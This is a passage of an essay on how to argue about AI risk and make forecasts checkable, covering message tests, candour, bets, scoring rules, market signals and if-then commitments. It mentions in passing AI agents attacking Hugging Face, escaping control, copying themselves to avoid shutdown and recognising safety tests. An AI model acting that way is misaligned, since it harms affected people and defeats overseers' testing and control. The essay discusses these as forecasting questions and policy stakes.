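The third explanation fits a test from summer 2026 fairly well. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups whose members turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In July, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe seemed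 less far-fetched to them.

Engagious recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing the attack, then possible catastrophes, and finally specific rules. But the researchers also changed the script in other ways, admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction and dropping the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe about themselves. Because of these changes, and because the researchers don't report how many people took part, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from describing the attack.

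### Tests that point the other way

Other studies have found that warnings of catastrophe can persuade people. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52 percent of people were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, and 56 percent were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. In two of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

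Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes blocking states from regulating AI. Seventy percent of voters supported major fines for AI companies if a chatbot persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69 percent supported them if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. People who rank extinction last as a reason to act may still want to punish a company that loses control of its AI.

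These results don't really contradict the ranking, because the studies measured different things. Someone can come to think extinction is more likely and still sign the petition about children first.

Most of these studies recorded people's reactions on the same day, so they can't show whether anyone's beliefs changed for long. They also can't show whether the change was an improvement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that the share of people who felt very or completely confident in their estimate of the risk rose from 17 to 28 percent at the Harvard event where Nate Soares spoke. Confidence rose most among people who had previously heard only a little about the subject. An hour-long event can probably make newcomers feel sure without making them well informed.

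A message can also succeed without being true. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) analyses tests of more than a thousand political videos and finds that economic populism about AI raised support for Democrats more than other topics did. Its sample script says that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, without giving a source for the projection. The tests measured support for a party, so a false forecast could score as well as an accurate one.

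### Saying the whole thing

Nate Soares thinks people who fear extinction should say so plainly. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that listeners will treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take the danger seriously if the speaker treats it as obvious and serious. He doesn't recommend rudeness, but he objects to people who mainly fear superintelligence and talk only about terrorists using AI to make weapons.

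Soares's evidence is mostly personal. At a dinner with an elected official, he had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but their boldest remarks were along the lines of "AI might help Iran with nuclear material." The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years. Soares also asked seven national security professionals to endorse his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time.

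Soares acknowledges that this evidence is selective. Few of the celebrities he emailed without an introduction replied, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. People can also endorse a book without agreeing that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone.

Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from the governor's veto of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The friend, who had helped draft the bill, thought a milder one might have passed. Soares thought it was already too mild, because politicians saw it as red tape for an ordinary industry. He says a proposal for annual reports seems "fishy" if its supporters really expect everyone to die. He admits the outcome fits both explanations.

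A volunteer for Alex Bores's campaign in New York had an experience similar to Soares's. In *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, the volunteer reports that about 90 percent of the voters they spoke to stayed for a full conversation about AI, including the possibility that people "could lose control" of it. But the volunteer also judged who had been persuaded. One commenter suggested that voters had a different worry, and took "control" to mean that companies and governments were using AI in ways ordinary people couldn't influence.

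The Harvard results show that a blunt talk can persuade a willing audience, but not that it persuades better than a softened one. Researchers could test Soares's advice by randomly giving people a blunt or a softened version of the same talk and questioning them again months later.

Some commenters on Soares's essay accepted its case for candour but warned against treating a belief as obvious when the listener finds it strange. The listener may wonder if you think they're stupid, and feel less free to object. People without extreme views can be candid too. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent can say so without embarrassment, and an optimist who privately puts it at 5 percent shouldn't tell an audience that it is zero.

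### Starting with milder harms

If people respond more to arguments about jobs and children, a speaker who mainly fears extinction will be tempted to talk about those instead. Critics can object that this misleads the audience about the speaker's reasons. Defenders usually reply that AI's effects on jobs and children are also real, so every statement is true.

The reply is right that this isn't lying, but true statements can still mislead a listener. Suppose a campaigner persuades a father to support AI audits by talking only about chatbots and teenagers. The father later reads that the campaigner expects AI to kill everyone and considers chatbots a minor problem. He may reasonably wonder what else the campaigner left out.

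There is also the practical problem that people want remedies for the harm that worried them. In Blue Rose Research's survey, 54 percent said the government's priority for workers who lose their jobs to AI should be creating new jobs. New jobs could help these workers a great deal without making superintelligence any safer. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over harm to children will lead to safety tests, audits and liability laws that also reduce catastrophic risks, but they concede that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

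A speaker can avoid most of these problems by giving their real reason and then explaining why the listener might agree for a different one. For example, a speaker could say, "I'm most worried about losing control of AI. You may care more about your children, and the tests I want would help protect them too." This is honest only if the tests would help protect children.

Being open about one's aims may not make an argument much less persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), another experiment with an AI system and believers in conspiracy theories, researchers told some participants beforehand that the system would try to change their minds. Their belief still fell by about 9 points. The researchers detected no difference from the standard conversations, but their estimate does not rule out that the warning weakened the effect by up to 6 points.

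### Arguing from the listener's own values

Many techno-optimists believe that exaggerated fear held back nuclear power. Someone who wants stricter AI safety can start their argument from that belief. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany decided to close its own reactors sooner, though none of them had failed. An AI disaster might similarly turn the public against useful AI, so even an optimist who thinks AI can't cause human extinction has a reason to want companies to prevent smaller disasters.

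The optimist may answer that alarmists did the damage to nuclear power, and that the same people are now doing it to AI. That is partly fair, but the alarm would have been much less persuasive without the accidents. The argument from nuclear power has a more serious limit, because it supports only enough caution to avoid a public scandal and gives no reason to think that AI could cause extinction.

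The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller spoke to a different audience in 2025, at the National Conservatism conference in Washington. He said superintelligence would ruin five things his listeners valued: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He spent little time on survival because, he said, many people seem "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction. Instead he described what conservatives could lose even if everyone lived. He said AI tutors would teach children the values of Californian liberals, husbands would no longer be breadwinners, and young people would prefer AI partners to human ones. He compared the spread of AI systems to mass immigration.

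Miller reported good questions and a lot of interest from conservative media, which is encouraging but doesn't show that he changed anyone's mind. His approach also had drawbacks. One reader asked whether he opposed atheism and genetic engineering, as the speech seemed to imply. Miller replied that he was an agnostic and had no objection to modest genetic selection, though he did oppose replacing people with machines. He had also urged his audience to treat developers of superintelligence as "traitors to our nation". That may please conservatives, but it is unlikely to win over the developers, whose cooperation would make any slowdown easier.

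### When an optimist talks to someone who is afraid

An optimist can easily make the opposite mistake by offering reassurance that the listener won't believe. In Blue Rose Research's survey of March 2026, 26 percent of Americans trusted leaders who said that AI wouldn't cause widespread job losses, while 67 percent distrusted them. Engagious's participants disbelieved many of the promises in a techno-optimist script, including huge gains in health and an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But the researchers were developing a case for safety rules, and a committed optimist might have written a better script.

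Toscano and Stone's survey suggests a more promising approach. They showed voters statements by public figures without naming the speakers. Of the optimistic statements, Sam Altman's about faster scientific progress did best, with 38 percent agreeing and 18 percent disagreeing. David Sacks's call to cut red tape so that American companies could win had 35 percent agreeing and 21 percent disagreeing. Voters split almost evenly on Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation, with 32 percent agreeing and 31 percent disagreeing. Pope Leo XIV's statement had 60 percent support, but he was asking AI's builders to use moral judgement, which few people would object to.

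A frightened person probably cares most about safety, so an optimist can begin by explaining how AI finds flaws in hospital software before criminals do, or how it might help detect a new virus sooner. The optimist could also say what evidence would make them want to slow development. With someone worried about work, they could admit that some jobs will disappear and explain what would protect the people who lose them. As with the danger case, they should offer only arguments and safeguards they believe in.

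It also helps to avoid insulting the audience. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* says Andreessen would have made a powerful argument if he had stopped after describing how AI could save lives, but he added a list of enemies that included "tech ethics" and "risk management". This is one journalist's reaction, but the list is unlikely to have persuaded readers who work in risk management.

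### Choosing who speaks

The conservatives in Engagious's groups were unmoved by warnings from the heads of AI companies, so a famous name isn't enough to persuade. Soares suggests asking a dismissive listener what they know that Nobel laureates and heads of laboratories don't. An optimist can reply by naming experts who disagree, and the two sides then end up comparing lists of experts.

The messenger should suit the audience. Field describes 2022 interviews in which around 100 AI researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field to philosophical essays. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that safety groups were trying to reach the general public by recruiting video makers who already had followings and normally covered subjects such as romance novels and climate change. Viewers may trust someone they already follow, but popularity doesn't make a messenger right,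 and opponents can cite the recruitment as a reason for suspicion.

### Answering attacks on motive

Both sides attack each other's motives. Andreessen compared AI executives to bootleggers, and the campaign group Public Citizen accuses the industry of heavy lobbying and of setting up "phony" coalitions.

If someone stands to gain from a claim, that is a reason to check it, but it doesn't make the claim false. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos to a vetted group of partners because, it said, the model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. A sceptic might suspect the company of advertising its product by calling it dangerous. Suppose the sceptic thought the claim had a 40 percent chance of being true before Anthropic made it. If they think Anthropic would certainly have made the claim whether or not it was true, the announcement is no evidence and they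 should stay at 40 percent. If they think the announcement had a 90 percent chance of being made if the claim was true and a 60 percent chance if it was false, they should go up to 50 percent. Anthropic's interest doesn't justify going below 40 percent in either case.

The sceptic can then look for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic. If the model reports a flaw in a program, the program's developers can check whether the flaw exists. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't follow that the government should restrict rival models, and Anthropic's interest in that conclusion needs separate scrutiny. The sceptic can use the same method when an investor says AI will cure diseases, because a drug trial can show whether patients recover, regardless of the investor's financial interest.

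An accusation about motives may also contain a factual claim that people can check. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the charge that talk of extinction creates hype and attracts investment. It offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and faster development then worried more people.

When someone attacks your motives, it is probably best to admit any conflict of interest you have and offer evidence they can check without trusting you. If the evidence is secret, as with a company's unpublished safety tests, the attack is harder to answer because they have only your word.

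### How well tested the advice is

Much of the advice on persuading people about AI comes from experience or from experiments on other subjects.

| Advice | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lead with jobs or children | Ranking test by Trippenbach and colleagues | Nobody measured later action |
| Describe a real incident before catastrophe | Engagious's focus groups | Several changes to the script at once |
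| As an optimist, emphasise science | Toscano and Stone's survey | Measured agreement, not persuasion |
| Rely on facts and admit your aim | Experiment in *Just the Facts* | About conspiracy theories |
| State your full belief boldly | Soares's experience | No comparison with a milder approach |
| Appeal to conservative values | Miller's experience | No measure of changed minds |
| Admit your interest when someone attacks it | Reasoning only | No test |

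Research on political persuasion gives some reason to doubt that tailoring an argument matters much. Argyle et al. (2025) found that AI messages customised to people's traits and beliefs changed their attitudes, but found no evidence that they worked much better than a single generic message, which also changed attitudes. In *Just the Facts*, the AI system was far less persuasive when researchers told it not to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. If the same is true of arguments about AI risk, speakers on both sides would gain more from improving their evidence than from guessing what their listeners value.

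## Making a case that later events can check

A forecaster's most convincing evidence is a record of having been right, but if a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to credit it. Survival would also be weak evidence of who was right. Suppose one person gives a 10 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 and another gives 0.1 percent. The first then gives survival a 90 percent chance and the second 99.9 percent. If people are still here in 2100, a listener who had thought both equally likely to be right should favour the second by only 53 to 47. The first could also cite the prevention paradox and argue that the warnings had worked.

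Both sides therefore have to predict earlier events on which they disagree. Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky both expect AI to become extremely capable, so a new drug or mathematical proof from AI wouldn't favor either's view, though it may count against someone who expected AI to stall. Whether AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown is a better question, as the search for cruxes suggested.

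### From a vague claim to a forecast

The claim "AI agents will get out of control" is almost impossible to check, because a worried person can point to any small accident as proof and an optimist can dismiss any accident as too small. A checkable version needs an event, a deadline, a judge and a probability. An example is "By the end of 2028, METR or a government testing institute will report that an AI system kept a copy of itself running for a week on computers its developer didn't control, without anyone having told it to." The worried person might give this a probability of 40 percent and the optimist 3 percent. They should also agree to cancel the forecast if nobody is testing for this by then.

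An optimist can do the same with the claim that AI will bring cures sooner, perhaps by predicting that American regulators will approve at least five AI-designed medicines by the end of 2030.

Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give people definite hypotheses to work with. If a scenario has ten independent details, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11 percent, though on average eight will be. It therefore makes more sense to grade such a scenario detail by detail than to reject it for a single mistake.

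*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) makes predictions in a format that is easy to copy. In each of five categories, from video games to mathematics, it names one task that the author gave AI about an 80 percent chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20 percent chance. If these estimates are sound, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and about one of the five harder ones.

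People often mistakenly choose a measure that tests a different claim. Scott Alexander gave a 25 percent chance that by 2027 AI would be able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a reader replied that employment in those jobs should then be collapsing by the end of 2027, and offered Alexander a bet in which he would lose $1,000 or win $3,000. Those odds are fair for an event with a 25 percent chance. But Alexander had also given only a 25 percent chance that employers would hand over half of the work within three years of AI becoming able to do it. Another reader calculated that the two estimates together imply about a 6 percent chance that employers would do so by 2030. At 6 percent, the bet would cost Alexander about $750 on average.

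The economist Bryan Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, did better. Karnofsky suspected that AI would change the world economy dramatically, for better or worse, while Caplan expected the change to take decades, as it did with electricity. Caplan calls this description of their disagreement "vague poetry" in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Under the terms of their bet, Karnofsky can win $5,000 if inflation-adjusted world output reaches four times a stated earlier level by the end of 2044. Caplan decides whether this has plausibly happened, so Karnofsky is relying on him to judge honestly.

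Sceptics can register forecasts too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) lists a critic's expectations for the end of 2027, including that "nothing particularly scary happens" and that AI still won't be meaningfully improving itself. The critic deserves credit for publishing them in advance, but "particularly scary" has no agreed meaning. Ajeya Cotra and Jerry Kaplan would probably disagree about whether the Hugging Face attack has already proved the first prediction wrong.

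### Scoring a forecast

A common way to grade probabilities is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Squaring the error gives people a reason to be honest. Someone who believes an event has a 70 percent chance can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying so. If they exaggerate and say 100 percent, they can expect a worse score, 0.30, because squaring penalizes large errors so heavily.

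A single result is weak evidence of who forecasts better. If one person gives an event a 70 percent chance and another gives it 10 percent, the second will get the better score 30 percent of the time even if the first is exactly right. If they made the same forecasts for ten unrelated events, again with 70 percent being right, the second would come out ahead only about 1 percent of the time. But forecasts about AI are rarely unrelated. One new training method may raise the scores on ten benchmarks at once, so ten correct forecasts may provide only as much evidence as two or three unrelated ones.

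### The scenario writers' records

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, published an earlier scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded the scenario's predictions for the first three years.

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
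| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The original gives totals of 8 and 6 for the last two columns, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.) The share of correct predictions fell from 78 percent in the first year to 44 percent in the third, as we would expect for predictions made further ahead. One person graded the predictions and had to decide where each one began and ended, so we can't compare the percentages directly with another forecaster's.

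Kokotajlo reviewed the scenario with the editor Clara Collier. According to *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he correctly predicted training runs costing over $100 million, American restrictions on chip sales to China, and models that think for longer before they answer. He also predicted that safety researchers would set up situations in which an AI could gain by betraying people, and that people would argue about the confusing results. He was wrong about how quickly companies could build chip factories. He also wrongly expected a flood of AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political systems, and the board game Diplomacy to become a training ground for AI agents.

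There has been less time to check *AI 2027* against events. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as it had predicted. It had expected the best score on a programming benchmark to rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5 percent. OpenAI's yearly revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, more than the $18 billion predicted.

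They got 65 percent by averaging across categories, such as computing power and revenue. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75 percent, but seven of those were about computing power. They chose the less flattering method, which makes their grading more believable. They also disclosed that a graph published with the scenario contained an error. The length of programming tasks AI could complete was growing at 66 percent of the pace predicted in that graph, but at 104 percent of the pace in the corrected one.

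The AI Futures Project admits that it also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, because it published before METR's experiment found that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. By the end of the year, the speed-up had only reached roughly the level that the project had assumed as its starting point.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) is a partly independent check on *AI 2027*, since the company's forecasters had contributed the most cautious dates to that project. They were struck by how closely some events matched its story. *AI 2027* had predicted that a model trained to write code would also turn out to be good at hacking, and Anthropic described Claude Mythos' hacking skills as a by-product of general improvements. FutureSearch moved its median date for AI that outperforms the best programmers from 2032 to 2031.

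Some of the other matches are loose. In the scenario, people who sympathise with AI safety lose their positions inside a laboratory in 2027. FutureSearch compares this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which a judge later blocked. A sympathetic reader can find many parallels of that kind in a long story. FutureSearch acknowledges that it can't measure how many details were right or how close they came.

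Kokotajlo also gets attention partly because he did well. *2025 in AI predictions* lists bold forecasts that failed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. Another forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, that year. None did, though about nine months after the deadline OpenAI claimed to have solved one. If enough people publish scenarios, some will look prophetic by luck. A fair comparison would include everyone's forecasts, collected before the results were known.

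### Scoring the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides such a collection. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of its 172 questions. Superforecasters and subject experts both underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of it, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, while the experts had given 24.6 percent.

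The experts' advantage disappeared when the organisers included the other subjects, leaving them and the superforecasters about equally accurate overall. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts missed by more. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Individually, members of both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

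The most surprising result was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. If we treat this as a yes-or-no question, their Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84, which look similarly bad even though the experts thought the event almost four times as likely. The Brier score doesn't separate small probabilities well, and these matter most in arguments about extinction. A logarithmic score would separate them better, because the difference between two forecasts' scores depends on the ratio of their probabilities.

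### Does accuracy about AI's abilities earn trust about catastrophe?

The organisers also checked whether the most accurate forecasters were more or less worried about the long run. The correlation was close to zero for every risk they examined, so for now neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, however, and a link could still appear when the next large group of questions comes due in 2030.

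A good record of predicting AI's abilities should still affect how likely people think a catastrophe is, because a catastrophe requires powerful AI. A listener might think there is a 30 percent chance that AI will surpass people at nearly all work by 2040, and a 5 percent chance that such AI would then cause a catastrophe, which makes her overall estimate 1.5 percent. If the scenario writers' success persuades her to raise the first figure to 70 percent, her overall estimate more than doubles, to 3.5 percent, even though she has learned nothing about how such AI would behave.

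The second figure, the chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe, is harder to test. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can check whether a model is aligned as they would check a benchmark score, at least until something goes badly wrong. Even the link between benchmarks and powerful AI is disputed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree by many years about when AI will match people, if one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real work.

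Several of Kokotajlo's mistakes concerned how companies, governments and voters would use AI, which matters because forecasts of catastrophe depend heavily on how those same groups respond. He rejects one version of this criticism, that he overestimates how fast AI spreads, and notes that he predicted hundreds of millions of chatbot users for 2026 when there are billions. When Collier asked how much his record should move her towards believing him in general, he said, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

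### Betting on the end of the world

A bet makes people agree on terms and gives them a reason to be careful, as Paul Ehrlich and Julian Simon found when they bet on metal prices. An ordinary bet on human extinction doesn't work, because someone who correctly predicted extinction couldn't collect the winnings.

Caplan and Yudkowsky solved this in January 2017 by having the optimist pay first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 (Caplan, 2017). If AI that nobody controls hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. They agreed that Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth".

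The bet is an imperfect measure of Yudkowsky's belief in doom because his expected gain also depends on interest rates. If he could earn 2 percent a year after inflation, $100 would grow to about $129 by 2030, and he would expect to profit only if he thought the chance of doom was above 35 percent. Above 5.5 percent interest, the money would more than double, and he would expect to profit even if he thought doom was impossible. Caplan therefore regards it mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5 percent. The economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, apart from the publicity.

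Yudkowsky also warned readers not to treat the bet as a considered forecast. He joked that he was using Caplan's luck to save the world. Caplan kept winning his bets, while Yudkowsky had just lost two bets of several thousand dollars, on a Go match and the 2016 presidential election.

Other people have since made larger bets. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan describes his second, in which he paid Greg Colbourn $250 in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 in 2030. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a bet with an earlier deadline, the end of 2027. Colbourn thought advanced AI was at most five years away and had about a 90 percent chance of causing doom, while his opponent put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million.

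A pessimist who is paid first may spend the money and be unable to repay it, while one who keeps it safe for repayment gains little from having it. Bets on earlier events avoid this problem because both people expect to be alive to collect. Someone who can't find an opponent can still stake their reputation, as a chatbot suggested in an exchange reported in Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk*.

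### Cowen's challenge to short the market

Tyler Cowen thinks the stock market already offers a suitable bet. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he tells people who fear AI to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts, contracts that let the holder sell shares at an agreed price and so pay off in a crash. He suspects few of them do this because "deep down" they don't believe it will be that bad.

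The journalist Tom Chivers replied that he expects AI to boost the economy enormously, with a smaller chance that it kills everyone. Betting against shares would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Cowen answers that in most bad scenarios people would become alarmed before the end, so share prices would fall and those who had bet against them could profit.

Some critics said that by the time anyone became alarmed, AI would already control everything. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen finds this odd, because the people saying it are already alarmed. He asks why, if they can see the danger coming, investors won't see it too as the evidence builds. This is a fair question for anyone who says the evidence is plain, but it has less force against someone who relies on a theoretical argument and expects most investors to keep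 rejecting it.

The puts are worth buying only if a crash is likely enough to come while the payout would still be useful. Suppose $5,000 of puts would pay $100,000 if share prices halved within a year. They break even if the chance of that is 5 percent. A person might give AI a 3 percent chance of ending the world that year but expect a crash beforehand in only a third of those cases. The risk from AI would then add 1 percentage point to their estimate of the chance of a payout. Someone who expects several severe but survivable disasters first has a much better reason to buy, and Cowen's challenge is strongest against people with that view.

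Hope and fear about AI can also cancel out in share prices. Investors often value shares by dividing a year's profits by the gap between the return they require and the growth they expect. With a required return of 7 percent and growth of 2 percent, shares are worth 20 times profits. Someone who adds a 3 percent yearly chance that everybody dies, but expects AI to raise growth to 5 percent, also gets 20. Shapira's own "doomer" valuation similarly matched the market's actual price of about 20 times expected profits. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, the political writer Matthew Yglesias (2026) notes that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, including a tip to buy Nvidia that paid off well.

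Cowen's conclusion about what people secretly believe doesn't follow, since plenty of people feared nuclear war in 1962 without betting against the stock market. He does have a good answer to anyone who says their Nvidia shares prove their sincerity, because shares usually earn a normal return even when the buyer's theory is wrong. For the same reason, owning technology shares doesn't prove that an optimist is sincere. An optimist who puts the risk of catastrophe at zero could give better evidence of that belief by offering to insure other people against AI disasters at a low price.

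Shapira concedes more to Cowen on interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if people expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates would be high whether they thought it would be good or bad. People would save less if they expected to be much richer or to die soon, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates. Since long-term real rates are low, either such AI is further off or investors are badly wrong about it.

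Newer research makes this signal harder to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined American bond yields around 30 major model releases. Long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, mainly after releases that forecasters took as a sign of faster progress. Under the argument above, yields should have risen. But a model by Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), shows how AI could raise growth from 2 to 11 percent a year while lowering the return on the safest investments to nearly zero. Until economists agree which way AI should move interest rates, bond yields are weak evidence for either side.

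### If-then commitments

Opponents can agree on what to do about a danger without agreeing on how likely it is. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated sign appears. Karnofsky set out the idea in "If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction", a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. One of his examples is an AI system that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. If tests find that ability, the developer must protect the system from theft and keep users from getting such help. If the protections aren't ready, the developer must wait until they are.

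Suppose the protections would cost $200 million and are required only if the ability appears. An optimist who gives the ability a 5 percent chance of appearing expects to pay $10 million on average, while a worried person who gives it 60 percent expects to pay $120 million. Both can sign the commitment as long as they agree that the protections would be worth $200 million if the ability did appear. The optimist expects to give up little, and the worried person gets a promise of protections without first having to convince the optimist that the ability is likely to appear.

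The agreement can fail if the tests miss the warning sign, which becomes more likely as models learn to recognise tests. It also can't help with a danger that comes before the sign, so someone who expects the first serious failure to be fatal will want action sooner. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made part of such a commitment by saying that their view would be more likely to be wrong if AI began improving itself. They would still have to agree with their opponents on what governments should do if that happened.

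Companies can also change promises they made to themselves. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures weren't ready. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic had a reasonable argument, since a careful company that stops alone may lose the lead to a careless one. But it knew it had competitors when it made the original promise, and companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race.

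Milder commitments have lasted better. The AI Futures Project notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic raised their official ratings of their models' ability to help with biological weapons, which triggers stricter safeguards under each company's policy. Those safeguards cost money but don't require a company to fall behind its competitors.

A commitment is more credible if outsiders run the tests and the company can't cancel it alone. A law could achieve this, and so could a contract in which several companies agree to pause together. Optimists can ask for a matching promise, for example that a reporting rule will expire after three years if no model has shown the dangerous ability.

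### Proposals ready for a crisis

Governments make many decisions in a hurry. The free-market economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1982 that only a crisis produces real change, and that when one comes, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He had argued for floating exchange rates in 1953, and governments adopted them twenty years later, when the system of fixed rates collapsed.

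The political scientist John Kingdon described how such moments work in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He argued that the problems that worry people, specialists' proposals, and the political mood usually develop separately. A "policy window" opens when a problem becomes urgent, a workable proposal exists, and politicians want to act. It may close within weeks, so people who start drafting after the disaster are often too late.

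September 2026 was such a window. Dario Amodei published his plan for slowing development four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and the leading companies signed the White House accord before the end of the month. A voluntary accord doesn't need a vote in Congress, so it is much easier to finish before public attention moves on. Anyone who wanted a law would have needed a draft that specified the responsible agency, the companies covered and the funding for enforcement.

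Prepared proposals can also do harm. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 11, 2001, attacks, and it included surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years. After a crisis, people are tempted to present something they already wanted as the solution. People can check whether a proposal would have prevented or limited the incident. Mandatory sealed test environments and prompt reporting to outsiders might have limited the attack on Hugging Face. A ban on open-source models would not have stopped it, because OpenAI's models carried it out.

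Techno-optimists should prepare as well, because a frightened legislature may otherwise pass the first bill proposed. They could draft emergency rules that expire automatically, exempt existing medical uses, and give hospitals and power companies early access to the best defensive tools. The draft could also include a way to lift the rules if investigators find that the cause was ordinary negligence.

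### What speakers owe their opponents

People who want others to take their forecasts seriously should say in advance what would count against them. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and the rest as undecided, and states what evidence would reverse each verdict. A supporter of the danger case could commit to halving their estimate of the danger if testers give much more capable agents every opportunity to escape for three years and find hardly any attempts. An optimist could promise to support a slowdown if agents keep escaping after companies have fixed the faults that Kaplan blames.

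They should also keep a public list of their errors. *AI 2027* published its mistaken graph next to the corrected one, and Yudkowsky volunteered his lost bets in the comments on Caplan's blog. Readers can then judge how often a person is wrong and whether the mistakes all lean the same way. Someone who has twice predicted disaster too early, or twice wrongly predicted that progress would stall, should correct for that in the next forecast.

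Changing sides is easier when it is less humiliating. *My AI Predictions for 2027* looks forward to drinking eggnog and gloating at Christmas 2027. Cowen suggested that fear of AI is the "social glue" that holds his opponents' group together. Remarks like these can make people who are having doubts expect mockery if they change their minds. Collier, who calls herself a moderate by instinct, said that Kokotajlo's record made her nervous without endorsing everything he believes. Two opponents could make conceding easier by agreeing, before any results are in, that whoever loses a forecast will write the first account of what they missed and the winner will publish it unedited.
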